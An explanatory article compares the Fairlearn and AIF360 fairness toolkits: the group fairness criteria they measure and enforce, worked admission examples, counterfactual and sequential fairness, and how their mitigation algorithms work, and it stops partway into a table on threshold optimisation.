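# Fairlearn and AIF360: the fairness criteria they implement, and why counterfactual fairness and sequences of decisions lie largely outside them

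## The two toolkits, the fairness criteria and decisions made in sequence

Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) are open-source Python packages for measuring and reducing unfairness in machine-learning predictions. Banks, employers and courts use such predictions to help decide who gets a loan or a job and how long someone goes to prison. A model trained on past decisions that put one sex or ethnic group at a disadvantage can repeat that disadvantage in its predictions. Both packages let developers compare a model's predictions across groups, and both include mitigation algorithms, which change the data, the training or the predictions to reduce a measured disparity.

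What counts as a disparity depends on the definition of fairness. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the package, cites a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions and a proof that no system can satisfy all of them at once.

### Origins and current releases

Staff at IBM Research's laboratories in India and the United States built AIF360 as a summer project in 2018, according to IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*. They wanted to gather methods that other researchers had published and let users call them all in one standard way. The first version had nine mitigation algorithms and more than 71 metrics. In September 2020, LF AI, a foundation that supports open-source AI projects, announced that it had taken over AIF360 from IBM under vendor-neutral governance (LF AI, 2020).

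Fairlearn started smaller, with one algorithm for yes-or-no predictions. Miro Dudík of Microsoft Research began it in 2018 to accompany a single paper, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. He and a colleague, Hanna Wallach, then tried to bring the work into industry and found that few practitioners needed such an algorithm. According to Fairlearn's *About Us* page, people more often wanted a way to assess a model and guidance on which metric suited their field, so assessment became a main part of the package. A wider group of Microsoft developers joined in 2019, and since 2021 a community has run the project under neutral governance. Its maintainers warn that nobody can fully "debias" a system or guarantee that it is fair.

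The current versions are Fairlearn 0.14.0, released in June 2026, and AIF360 0.6.1, released in April 2024, according to a comparison of toolkits in Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*. There seems to be nothing newer. PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages, still lists 0.6.1 as the latest version of AIF360. At the end of July 2026, piwheels' *fairlearn*, a page on another package index, listed no release after 0.14.0, though Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has an entry for 0.15.0, which is in development. Fairlearn's maintainers have released four versions since AIF360's last release.

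### Criteria that compare groups

*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses university admission to show how the criteria differ. A is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic across which one judges fairness, such as sex or ethnicity. Here it has two values, 0 and 1. Y is the true outcome, which is 1 for an applicant who would do well at the university and 0 for one who would not. Ŷ is the decision, 1 for admission and 0 for refusal. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is then the probability of admission among applicants in group 0.

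Demographic parity holds when every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Exam results and aptitude do not enter into it. Equal opportunity concerns only the applicants who would do well, and it holds when the university admits the same share of them from each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

That share is the true positive rate. Equalized odds adds a condition on the applicants who would not do well. The university must admit the same share of them from each group too, and this share is the false positive rate:

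P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds and equal opportunity come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

The same decisions can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose 200 people apply to the university from each group, and 100 of them would do well in group 0 but only 50 in group 1. The university admits 80 of the 100 and 40 of the 50, which is 80 per cent each time, so equal opportunity holds. It also admits 20 per cent of those who would not do well, 20 out of 100 in group 0 and 30 out of 150 in group 1, so equalized odds holds too. But demographic parity fails, because the university has admitted 100 people from group 0 and only 70 from group 1. If it admitted 30 more people from group 1 who would not do well, demographic parity and equal opportunity would both hold, but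 equalized odds would fail because the false positive rate in group 1 would double to 40 per cent.

Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for allowing this sort of repair. A university could satisfy the criterion by admitting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. This could happen unintentionally if its model had little training data on one group. They also object that when success rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor, one that admits exactly the applicants who would do well. Equalized odds always allows such a predictor.

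All of these formulas use only A, Y and Ŷ. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because anyone who knows how often each combination of group, outcome and decision occurs can check them, without seeing what was in an applicant's file or how the model used it. They chose this limit deliberately, since going further would have required causal assumptions about particular features. Other writers call the criteria association-based, because they measure whether group and decision go together, not why. All of them are forms of group fairness, which compares averages between groups. According to its project description on PyPI, Fairlearn takes the group fairness approach.

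### Similar people, similar decisions

A university can meet a group criterion and still treat a particular applicant badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave several examples in which demographic parity holds and yet the result is, from one person's point of view, "blatantly unfair". They proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. To make it exact, they allow decisions to involve chance, so that each applicant x has a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. They also assume a distance d(x, y) between any two applicants, which is small when the two are alike for the purpose at hand. A decision rule is fair if, for every pair of applicants,

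D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are. If the only outcomes are admission and refusal, the simplest choice of D is just the gap between the two chances of admission. Two applicants at a distance of 0.05 could then have chances of 60 and 65 per cent, but not 60 and 80.

Individual fairness depends on the choice of d. Dwork and colleagues concede that finding a suitable distance is one of the hardest parts of their scheme, and they suggest that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organization might propose one. If a university measured similarity by exam scores alone, any bias in the exam would carry over into its decisions. Dwork and colleagues also prove that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only when the two groups, taken as a whole, are close together under d.

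### Counterfactual fairness

Another criterion for fairness to an individual comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which calls a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. The paper defines this counterfactual with a structural causal model, which consists of the observed variables, unobserved background factors that none of the observed variables cause, and an equation for each observed variable that produces its value from its direct causes and the background factors.

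An example model has one equation, exam score = aptitude + 10 × A, where A is the applicant's group (0 or 1) and aptitude is an unobserved background factor. Applicants in group 1 gain ten points, perhaps because they had better access to coaching. A university admits everyone who scores 70 or more, so an applicant from group 0 who scores 65 is rejected. Working out what would have happened to this applicant in group 1 takes three steps.

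1. Infer the background factors ("abduction"). A score of 65 with A = 0 implies an aptitude of 65.
2. Change the sensitive attribute ("action"). Set A to 1 and leave aptitude alone.
3. Recompute everything that depends on A ("prediction"). The score becomes 75.

The university would have admitted this applicant had they been in group 1, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. A cut-off on aptitude would be fair in this sense, and the university can recover aptitude by subtracting 10 × A from the score. The comparison is with the same applicant in the other group, not with a real member of group 1 who also scored 65. By the same equation, that person has an aptitude of 55 and is a weaker applicant.

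In most models the data do not pin down the background factors exactly, and abduction gives a range of values with probabilities attached. The general definition allows for this. Write Ŷ(a′) for the decision recomputed with A set to a′. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with features X = x and sensitive attribute A = a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision y and every value a′ that A can take. Both sides start from the same actual person, and the only difference is the value of A that goes into the equations.

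Kusner and colleagues show that a predictor meets this definition if it uses only variables that A does not cause, directly or indirectly. Deleting A from the data is not enough, because the exam score still reflects A. They tested the idea on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, using it to predict first-year grades. In one version they assumed that race and sex shift a student's entrance-exam score and earlier grades by fixed amounts. They estimated those shifts, subtracted them and predicted grades from what remained. The typical error was 0.918, against 0.894 for a model that only left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. If the assumed equations were right, making the predictions counterfactually fair raised the error by about 5 per cent compared with the full model.

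That is a big proviso, because infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even experimental data on every variable. No dataset can therefore fully confirm a claim about what would have happened to one person. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating such a model as a conjecture and revising it when new data contradict it. A university can check demographic parity from its admission records alone, but to check counterfactual fairness it also needs a theory of how those records came about.

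### One decision or many

The university's decisions so far have been single-stage, meaning that it decides once about each applicant and the decision has no effect on later data or decisions. Wang and colleagues describe PowerED, a 12-week programme for patients at risk of harm from opioids, in which software instead chose a treatment for each patient every week, using the pain and opioid use the patient had reported for the week before. The treatments were an automated call of under five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, and a 20-minute live call with a counsellor, whose time was scarce. A policy is a rule that chooses an action at each step from what is known about a person so far. The software used reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning a policy that maximizes total reward over many steps.

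In a sequence like this, the sensitive attribute has more ways to affect a decision. Wang and colleagues cite research that Hispanic Americans, for cultural reasons, often report fewer pain conditions although they are more sensitive to pain. A policy that ignores ethnicity could still give such patients less counselling, because a low pain report looks like a low need. This week's treatment may also change what the patient reports next week, so ethnicity can influence a decision in week ten through any of the nine weeks before it. Wang and colleagues extend counterfactual fairness to sequences by requiring that, at every step, the probability of each action be the same as it would have been had the person's sensitive attribute been different, with other background factors and past actions held fixed.

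Earlier decisions also determine what a decision-maker learns. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank, which never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. The bank may also hold less data on groups that lenders excluded in the past. The missing outcomes are a particular problem for equal opportunity, because computing a true positive rate requires knowing Y for the people who were refused. Early work also found that enforcing fairness at every step can cause harm in the long run, according to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026). Research on this goes back to a 2018 analysis of lending by Liu and colleagues.

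### A claim about the two packages

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply these distinctions to Fairlearn and AIF360 in *PyCFRL*, published in the *Journal of Open Source Software* on 31 August 2026. The paper presents PyCFRL, a Python library for learning counterfactually fair policies from recorded data. They write that Fairlearn and AIF360 provide tools for mitigating bias in single-stage predictions under "statistical association-based fairness criteria such as demographic parity and equal opportunity". They add that existing libraries do not focus on counterfactual fairness and "cannot be easily extended to the general RL setting" (RL is reinforcement learning). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the same claim in the same words in the October 2025 preprint.

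The passage belongs to the part of the paper that argues for a new library, so Zhang and colleagues have some interest in the gap existing. They cite Bellamy and colleagues for AIF360 and *Fairlearn*, by Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), for Fairlearn. The AIF360 paper dates from the package's launch, and PyPI lists eleven releases in all, so the paper cannot establish what version 0.6.1 contains.

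Readers can easily check parts of the claim in the code and documentation, which show which criteria the packages implement and whether they accept data on repeated decisions. The statement about counterfactual fairness is less precise, because a library might include a causal method among dozens of others and still not "focus" on the subject. Whether someone could easily extend either package to reinforcement learning is an engineering judgement, and Zhang and colleagues do not report having tried.

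## Which criteria the two packages implement and what data they accept

Fairlearn and AIF360 overlap heavily on group fairness. Both can measure demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Their mitigation algorithms can also enforce these criteria by pushing a model's predictions towards meeting them, exactly or within a tolerance. In the table, "Both" means that a package can measure and enforce a criterion.

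| Criterion | Fairlearn | AIF360 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Both | Both |
| Equal opportunity | Both | Both |
| Equalized odds | Both | Both |
| Error rate parity | Both | Both |
| Bounded group loss | Both | Both |
| Group criteria for intersecting groups, such as older women | Both | Both |
| Conditional demographic disparity | Measured, through control features | Measured |
| Differential fairness | No metric | Measured |
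| Individual fairness | No metric | Both |
| Counterfactual fairness | Neither | No metric; one causal algorithm, FairAdapt |

The Fairlearn entries are based on Fairlearn's *Mitigations* page and its metrics documentation. Most of the AIF360 entries are based on AIF360's *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference*, which covers the functions written in the style of scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library for Python.

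Error rate parity holds when predictions are wrong equally often in every group:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y) for every group a

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, so a university could satisfy it by wrongly admitting 10 per cent of one group and wrongly refusing 10 per cent of the other.

Bounded group loss sets a ceiling instead of asking for equality. A loss is a number for how far a prediction is from the truth, and the average loss in each group must not exceed a chosen limit ζ:

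E[loss(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a

Here f(X) is the prediction for someone with features X. The prediction could be a grade or an income as well as a yes or no. One group may still get much better predictions than another, as long as both stay under the limit.

The columns are similar partly because the two packages share code. According to AIF360's documentation, its exponentiated gradient reduction algorithm takes fairness constraints as Fairlearn objects. An AIF360 notebook, *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, lists five constraints that a user can choose this way: demographic parity, equalized odds, error rate parity, true positive rate parity, and false positive rate parity. A user can also supply other Fairlearn constraints, which makes bounded group loss available in AIF360.

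AIF360 has many more ready-made metrics than Fairlearn, but Bellamy and colleagues point out that many of them are functions of the same four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The "average odds difference" is the mean of two gaps between groups, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. AIF360's documentation says that a value of 0 indicates equal odds, but the mean is also 0 if one group's true positive rate is ten points higher and its false positive rate ten points lower. AIF360 has other versions that avoid this problem by using absolute differences.

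### Ten people in both packages

Fairlearn's main measurement tool is MetricFrame. A user gives it a metric and three columns of equal length: the true outcomes, the predictions and the sensitive attribute. MetricFrame splits the rows by group, calculates the metric for each group, and can then return the largest difference or the smallest ratio between groups.

Fairlearn's documentation includes an example with ten people but no real-world setting. If we again imagine a university choosing applicants, a true outcome of 1 means that the applicant would do well, and a prediction of 1 means admission.

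| Person | Sex | True outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Female | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Female | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Female | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Female | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Male | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Male | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Male | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Male | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Male | 0 | 1 |

The university admits four of the five women and two of the five men. The demographic parity gap is therefore 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

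Equal opportunity depends only on the people with a true outcome of 1. All five women would do well, and the university admits four of them, a true positive rate of 0.8. Two of the men, persons 8 and 9, would do well, and it admits one of them, a rate of 0.5. The gap is 0.3. Equalized odds is impossible to assess here because no woman has a true outcome of 0, which leaves the women's false positive rate undefined.

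AIF360's original interface asks for more information before it does the same arithmetic.

1. The user loads the rows into a dataset object, with every value as a number, and names the column that holds the outcome and the column that holds the sensitive attribute.
2. The user specifies which label is favourable. This matters because 1 is not always good news: in a model that predicts arrests, the favourable label is the one for not being arrested.
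3. The user makes a second dataset with the model's predictions in place of the true outcomes.
4. The user passes both datasets to a metric object and names the privileged and unprivileged groups. Bellamy and colleagues define a privileged group as one that has historically had a systematic advantage.

AIF360 then subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's rate, so its gaps can be positive or negative. The two gaps are +0.4 and +0.3 if men are the privileged group, and −0.4 and −0.3 if women are. If the user does not choose a privileged group, AIF360's dataset object uses the group with the highest numeric code, so the sign can depend on whether men are coded as 0 or 1. Fairlearn subtracts the smallest rate from the largest, so its gap is never negative and does not show which group has the higher rate.

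With three or more groups, the packages can differ on the size of the gap as well as its sign. Suppose a university admits 50 per cent of the privileged group, 80 per cent of a second group and 20 per cent of a third, and the second and third groups are the same size. If the user lists both of them as unprivileged, AIF360 pools them, finds an average of 50 per cent and returns a gap of 0. Fairlearn compares 80 per cent with 20 per cent and returns 0.6. AIF360 has separate functions that calculate a metric for each group or compare each group with everyone else, but the user has to know to call them.

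AIF360's function for conditional demographic disparity has no input for a variable other than the protected attributes, although a conditional metric normally compares groups within levels of another variable, such as income. For each group, the function subtracts the group's share of all admissions from its share of all refusals. It then averages the differences, weighted by group size. In the example, women receive one of the four refusals and four of the six admissions, which gives −0.42. Men receive three of the four refusals and two of the six admissions, which gives +0.42. The average is 0, although the university admits women at twice the rate of men. By the documented formula, the result is 0 whenever the groups are equal in size.

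Fairlearn uses "control features" to compare groups within subsets of the data. Its *Intersecting Groups* page gives the example of a lender that expects to approve richer applicants more often but wants to compare ethnic groups within each income band. With income band as a control feature, MetricFrame returns a separate gap for each band. The page advises using control features with caution, because past discrimination may have affected who is in which band.

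Both packages can also cross several sensitive attributes, such as sex and age. The groups quickly become small. In an example on the same Fairlearn page, 18 people fall into six groups, the largest with six members, and the true positive rate runs from 0 to 100 per cent. AIF360's differential fairness metric summarizes such comparisons in one number, ε. For any two groups s and t and any decision y, it requires

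e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | s) / P(Ŷ = y | t) ≤ e^ε

AIF360 smooths the counts so that tiny groups do not produce extreme ratios, then returns the largest ε required for any pair of groups. Without smoothing, ε for the ten applicants is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, because the university refuses men three times as often as women.

### What the inputs leave out

MetricFrame takes the true outcome, the decision and the sensitive attribute, and optionally control features and sample weights. It does not require an applicant's other data, so its standard fairness metrics are "oblivious" in Hardt and colleagues' sense. The gap among the ten applicants would be 0.4 whether the men had weaker aptitude or had received less coaching for the exam.

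An AIF360 dataset holds the other features, and a few metrics use them, such as "consistency", which checks whether similar people have similar labels. But the dataset has no field for a causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which. Only FairAdapt takes such a graph as input.

Neither package has an input for the time of a decision, the actions that came before it or the reward that followed. AIF360's documentation lists every field of a dataset: features, labels, scores, protected attributes, names, weights and metadata. The metadata records the dataset's own history, including which algorithm changed it and what it looked like before. A developer could add last week's treatment as a feature, but AIF360 would treat it as an ordinary number, with no link to the row it came from.

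Data from PowerED, an opioid programme in which software chose one of three treatments for each patient every week, would also be hard to enter. According to AIF360's documentation, the dataset object behind its classification metrics allows only two label values, one favourable and one unfavourable, so a developer would have to reduce the choice to something like "live call or not". Fairlearn's MetricFrame accepts more than two classes. Equal opportunity is a problem in either package because it requires a true label for each row, and nobody knows which treatment was right for a given patient in a given week.

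### Repeated decisions as separate rows

A developer can enter each week of such a programme as a separate row. Both packages will still return a number, but it will describe weeks rather than people.

By default, every row in an AIF360 dataset has a weight of 1, which the documentation defines as one person or entity, so someone with twelve weekly rows would count as twelve people. Suppose one patient stays all twelve weeks and gets nine live calls, while another leaves after three weeks without any. The rate of live calls is 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent, if counted by row, but 37.5 per cent, the average of 75 per cent and 0, if counted by patient. If some patients in a group drop out sooner, perhaps because they got less help, they count for less in that group's rate.

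A developer can make each patient count equally by weighting each row by one divided by that patient's number of rows, but the result still doesn't depend on the order of events. If one group gets live calls in weeks one to six and recorded calls in weeks seven to twelve, and the other group gets the reverse, each group receives live calls in half its rows. Demographic parity therefore holds, even though one group waited six weeks for a counsellor.

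In Fairlearn, the developer could use the week number as a control feature. MetricFrame would then return a gap of 1.0 in every week and expose the delay. But it would still compare different patients within each week without following anyone from one week to the next, so it could not show whether a short call in week three changed the pain that a patient reported in week four, or whether that report then led to another short call.

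Repeated rows for the same patient also tend to make confidence intervals too narrow. MetricFrame can estimate these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many samples from the rows and measuring how much the metric varies. It has no input that identifies which rows belong to the same person, so it treats them as independent, even though a patient's data are often similar from week to week.

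### Why the projects have this scope

Fairlearn's maintainers chose group fairness deliberately. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines unfairness by the harm a system does to people rather than by its causes, such as prejudice in society or too little data on a group, because these causes are hard to tell apart and often make each other worse. Counterfactual fairness does not fit this approach well, since it depends on whether a sensitive attribute caused a decision.

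Fairlearn's maintainers concentrate on two kinds of harm, which they say are the easiest to measure. Allocation harms occur when a system withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or school places. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for some people than for others, as when face recognition makes more mistakes with one group. Other harms, such as search suggestions that repeat stereotypes, mostly fall outside the package. The maintainers also write that group metrics do not capture differences in individual experience or whether the procedure was fair, and that the mitigation algorithms' mathematical guarantees do not make the results fair.

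Fairlearn expanded beyond yes-or-no predictions because of demand from users, which had also made assessment a main part of the package. According to Fairlearn's account of its history, the founders learned that many real problems involved predicting a quantity or ranking people. In a list of priorities on the same page, last updated in May 2021, the project invites contributions on "counterfactual estimation", along with ranking, text, speech and computer vision. The list does not define "counterfactual estimation", but the term often refers to estimating what would have happened under a different decision. That is not the same as counterfactual fairness, so the item may not be a plan to add that criterion.

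Recent releases have not moved in that direction. Fairlearn v0.13.0 added looser versions of some constraints and a 2013 method for learning fair representations of data, which AIF360 has had since its launch. Fairlearn v0.14.0 made only maintenance changes, such as support for a newer version of Python.

Bellamy and colleagues gave AIF360 a large collection of metrics because, they argue, no single metric suits every context and users should be free to pick one that fits their subject and their view of the world. They also write that the metrics and algorithms "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". They describe the package as dealing with distributive justice (who receives which benefits) and say future work could add compensatory justice (how fairly people are compensated for harm). Their plans mention counterfactual fairness only as a possible way to explain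 a metric's result to users. FairAdapt, an algorithm that changes the data, was added later.

Neither package measures how a decision changes a person's later situation, but Fairlearn's user guide warns about effects after deployment. It describes a "ripple effect trap", in which developers overlook how a new system changes the behaviour of the people around it. In its example, a bank introduces a credit score, and loan officers stop talking to clients and colleagues because they assume the score is good enough. The maintainers recommend thinking through such scenarios in advance. In Fairlearn's FAQ, they also advise teams to monitor a deployed model by checking whether the data on vulnerable groups has drifted, whether the harms are the ones they expected and whether users have changed their habits. A team could look for some of these changes by running MetricFrame on each month's data,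 but it would need other evidence to find out whether the model caused them. Weerts and colleagues add that an assessment may lead practitioners to argue against deploying a system.

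## How the mitigation algorithms enforce demographic parity and equal opportunity

In AIF360's *Getting Started*, pre-processing means changing the data, in-processing means changing the training, and post-processing means changing a finished model's predictions. Bellamy and colleagues point out that someone who can change neither the data nor the training can use only post-processing. A university that bought its admissions model from a supplier would often be in that position.

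### Changing the weight of each record

AIF360's Reweighing, a method that Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, leaves everyone's record as it is but gives each one a weight, which sets how much a mistake on that record counts in training. For someone in group a with label y, the weight is

P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

The denominator is the share of people who have this combination of group and label. The numerator is the share who would have it if group and label were unrelated. Combinations that are rarer than this therefore get a weight above 1.

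Suppose a university has records of 100 past students, 50 from each of two groups. The students who did well, 30 in group 0 and 10 in group 1, have the favourable label.

| Group | Label | People | Calculation | Weight | People × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Favourable | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.67 | 20 |
| 0 | Unfavourable | 20 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 1 | Favourable | 10 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
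| 1 | Unfavourable | 40 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.75 | 30 |

After weighting, 40 per cent of each group has a favourable label, so the labels satisfy demographic parity, but the model's predictions may not. If group membership were the model's only input, the weighted success rate would be the same for both groups and the model would treat them alike. But if the features showed exactly who would do well, the model could fit the data without error. The weights would then have no effect, and the model would still admit 60 per cent of group 0 and 20 per cent of group 1. Real data usually lie between these two cases. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) found that reweighing often left a substantial disparity.

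Reweighing needs the sensitive attribute only during training, and it needs a learning algorithm that accepts sample weights. A pre-processing step in scikit-learn normally passes on only the transformed data, so AIF360 provides a wrapper that calculates the weights and trains the model in one step.

### Training under a constraint

Agarwal and colleagues' own method also changes the weights, but it does so repeatedly, checking the model's predictions after each round. Fairlearn calls it ExponentiatedGradient, and AIF360 wraps the same code. The paper calls the approach a reduction because it turns the hard problem of training a fair model into a series of ordinary training problems.

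Let h be a classifier, which gives each applicant a 1 or a 0, and let Q be a randomized classifier, which picks one h from a collection, with set probabilities, each time it makes a prediction. For demographic parity, the problem is to

minimize err(Q) subject to |r(a) − r| ≤ ε for every group a

where err(Q) is the share of wrong predictions, r(a) is the admission rate in group a, r is the admission rate overall, and ε is the tolerance. The constraint compares each group with the overall rate, so one group can be ε above it and another ε below. The gap between the two can then be twice the number that the developer typed in. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, gives this factor of two in its entry on AIF360's version of a related algorithm, grid search.

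To solve the problem, Agarwal and colleagues move the constraints into the quantity to be minimized. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that acts as a price for breaking it. Every group needs two, one for a rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ over groups a of [λ(a, +) (r(a) − r − ε) + λ(a, −) (r − r(a) − ε)]

This expression, the Lagrangian L, defines a game between two players. One chooses the classifier to minimize L, and the other chooses the multipliers to maximize it. The multipliers cannot be negative or add up to more than a limit B. If a classifier violates a constraint, the second player can increase L by raising that constraint's multiplier. A classifier that keeps L small even against the best choice of multipliers must therefore come close to satisfying every constraint. The algorithm finds such a classifier in rounds.

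1. Start with equal multipliers. The "too high" and "too low" prices cancel out, so the first round trains an ordinary model.
2. Measure how far the model's admission rates in each group are from the overall rate. Add each violation, times a learning rate, to a running total for that constraint, and set the new multipliers in proportion to the exponential of these totals. The name "exponentiated gradient" comes from this step.
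3. Turn the multipliers into a cost for each possible prediction on each record, and train a new model to minimize the total cost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by changing their average choice so far. The result is a randomized classifier that picks one of the rounds with equal probability and uses the model from that round.

In step 3, refusing an applicant who would do well carries a penalty of 1, and refusing one who would not carries none, as in ordinary training. The algorithm changes only the penalty for admission, adding an amount δ that depends on the applicant's group. For example, the current multipliers might give δ = 0.2 for group 0, which the model admits too often, and δ = −0.2 for group 1. For an applicant in group 0 who would do well, the penalty for admission rises from 0 to 0.2, while the penalty for refusal stays at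 1. The difference, 0.8, becomes the record's weight. For an applicant in group 1 who would do well, the penalty for admission is −0.2, so the weight is 1.2.

If δ is above 1 or below −1, some labels flip. With δ = −1.2 in group 1, the penalty for admitting an applicant who would not do well is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is lower than the penalty for refusal. The algorithm then trains on that record as if its label were favourable, with a weight of 0.2. Fairlearn therefore describes the multipliers as causing both "reweighting and relabelling" of the data.

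### From demographic parity to equal opportunity

For equal opportunity, the algorithm stays the same and the constraint covers only the applicants who would do well:

|E[h(X) | A = a, Y = 1] − E[h(X) | Y = 1]| ≤ ε for every group a

The first term is the true positive rate in group a, and the second is the true positive rate overall. The multipliers now affect only records with a favourable label, and the adjustments must sum to zero across those records. Since 30 of them are in group 0 and 10 are in group 1, an adjustment of 0.1 in group 0 requires one of −0.3 in group 1. The table compares the resulting weights with those from Reweighing. Each of the two ExponentiatedGradient columns shows the weights from a single round.

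| Group and label | Reweighing | Demographic parity (δ = 0.2 and −0.2) | Equal opportunity (δ = 0.1 and −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, favourable | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Group 0, unfavourable | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Group 1, favourable | 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Group 1, unfavourable | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 |

Equalized odds needs a second set of multipliers for the people with unfavourable labels. With both sets, the method can reproduce the weights in the Reweighing column, using adjustments of 1/3 and −1 for the favourable labels and 0.5 and −0.25 for the others. It could not reproduce them with the demographic parity constraint, even though Kamiran and Calders were aiming for demographic parity, as Agarwal and colleagues note. Reweighing thus uses one fixed setting out of the many that the method could try.

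Other criteria also fit, as long as the developer can say whom each average covers before the model makes any predictions. Predictive parity doesn't fit, because it requires that the same share of admitted applicants do well in each group, and who is admitted depends on the model.

### Why the result is random

Some problems have no good solution without randomization. If the features of the 100 students reveal only each applicant's group and whether they would do well, a fixed rule has to admit all or none of the applicants who share a group and an outcome. The possible admission rates are 0, 40, 60 and 100 per cent in group 0, and 0, 20, 80 and 100 per cent in group 1. The rates are equal only if the rule admits everybody or refuses everybody. Refusing everybody makes fewer errors, but still gets 40 people wrong.

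A randomized classifier can do better by combining two rules. The accurate rule admits exactly the applicants who would do well, 60 per cent of group 0 and 20 per cent of group 1. The other refuses all of group 0 and admits all of group 1, which is what training produces once the adjustment δ passes 1. If the university uses the accurate rule with probability 5/7 and the other with probability 2/7, it admits 43 per cent of each group on average. The expected number of mistakes is 20, half as many as under the best fixed rule.

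Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the resulting classifier's error exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most 2ν, plus a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. They prove that each gap exceeds its limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, plus a sampling error that depends on the number of people the constraint covers. For most families of models, this sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Demographic parity can use all 50 people in group 1, but equal opportunity can use only the 10 who did well, which makes its sampling error about twice as large.

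These bounds are weak for very flexible models, which can memorize their training data. Such a model admits everyone in the training data who would do well, so equal opportunity appears to hold and the multipliers have nothing to correct. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a rival toolkit, gives an example in which Fairlearn's method left no gap on the training data but a gap of 8.8 percentage points on new data.

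For users who need a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, both packages have GridSearch, which tries a list of values for the adjustments, trains one model for each, and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. In the example above, no useful fixed rule gives equal rates, so GridSearch would have to leave a gap. The number of models it must train also grows quickly with the number of groups. With two groups, demographic parity requires a search over one number, because the adjustment for one group determines the other. With four groups, demographic parity requires three numbers and equalized odds requires six. Trying ten values of each would mean training 1,000 models for demographic parity and a million for equalized odds. ExponentiatedGradient scales better because its limit on the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of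 constraints.

Neither algorithm needs to know an applicant's group at prediction time, unless the developer has included it among the features.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer implements the method of Hardt and colleagues for a model that already produces scores. A single cut-off for everyone, such as admission above 0.5, usually gives groups different admission and error rates, so ThresholdOptimizer picks a separate cut-off for each group to make the chosen rates match.

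For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the choice of cut-offs depends on the ROC curve, a graph of a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible cut-off. A high cut-off gives a point near the bottom left, where both rates are close to zero. As the cut-off falls, both rates rise until everyone is above it. The higher the curve, the better the score separates people who would do well from people who would not.

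Each group has its own curve. For equal opportunity, the algorithm takes a target true positive rate, say 80 per cent, and finds the cut-off that produces it in each group. It then calculates overall performance, weighting each group by its size, and repeats this for other targets to find the best one. By default, Fairlearn uses demographic parity as the criterion and maximises accuracy, but users can choose another criterion and some other performance measures.

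Hardt and colleagues show that equal opportunity can be achieved without randomness if the groups' ROC curves are continuous. With real data, the curves move in steps. If only ten people in a group have positive labels, a single cut-off can give a true positive rate of 70 or 80 per cent, but not 75. ThresholdOptimizer may therefore have to choose at random between two cut-offs to match the groups exactly.

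Fairlearn's user guide shows this with a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. If a hospital offered follow-up care to everyone with a positive prediction, equal opportunity would mean that women and men who do return were equally likely to have been offered it. For women, the algorithm uses a cut-off of 0.110 with probability 0.63 and 0.096 with probability 0.37. For men, it nearly always uses 0.104.

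| Risk score | Women's chance of an offer | Men's chance of an offer |
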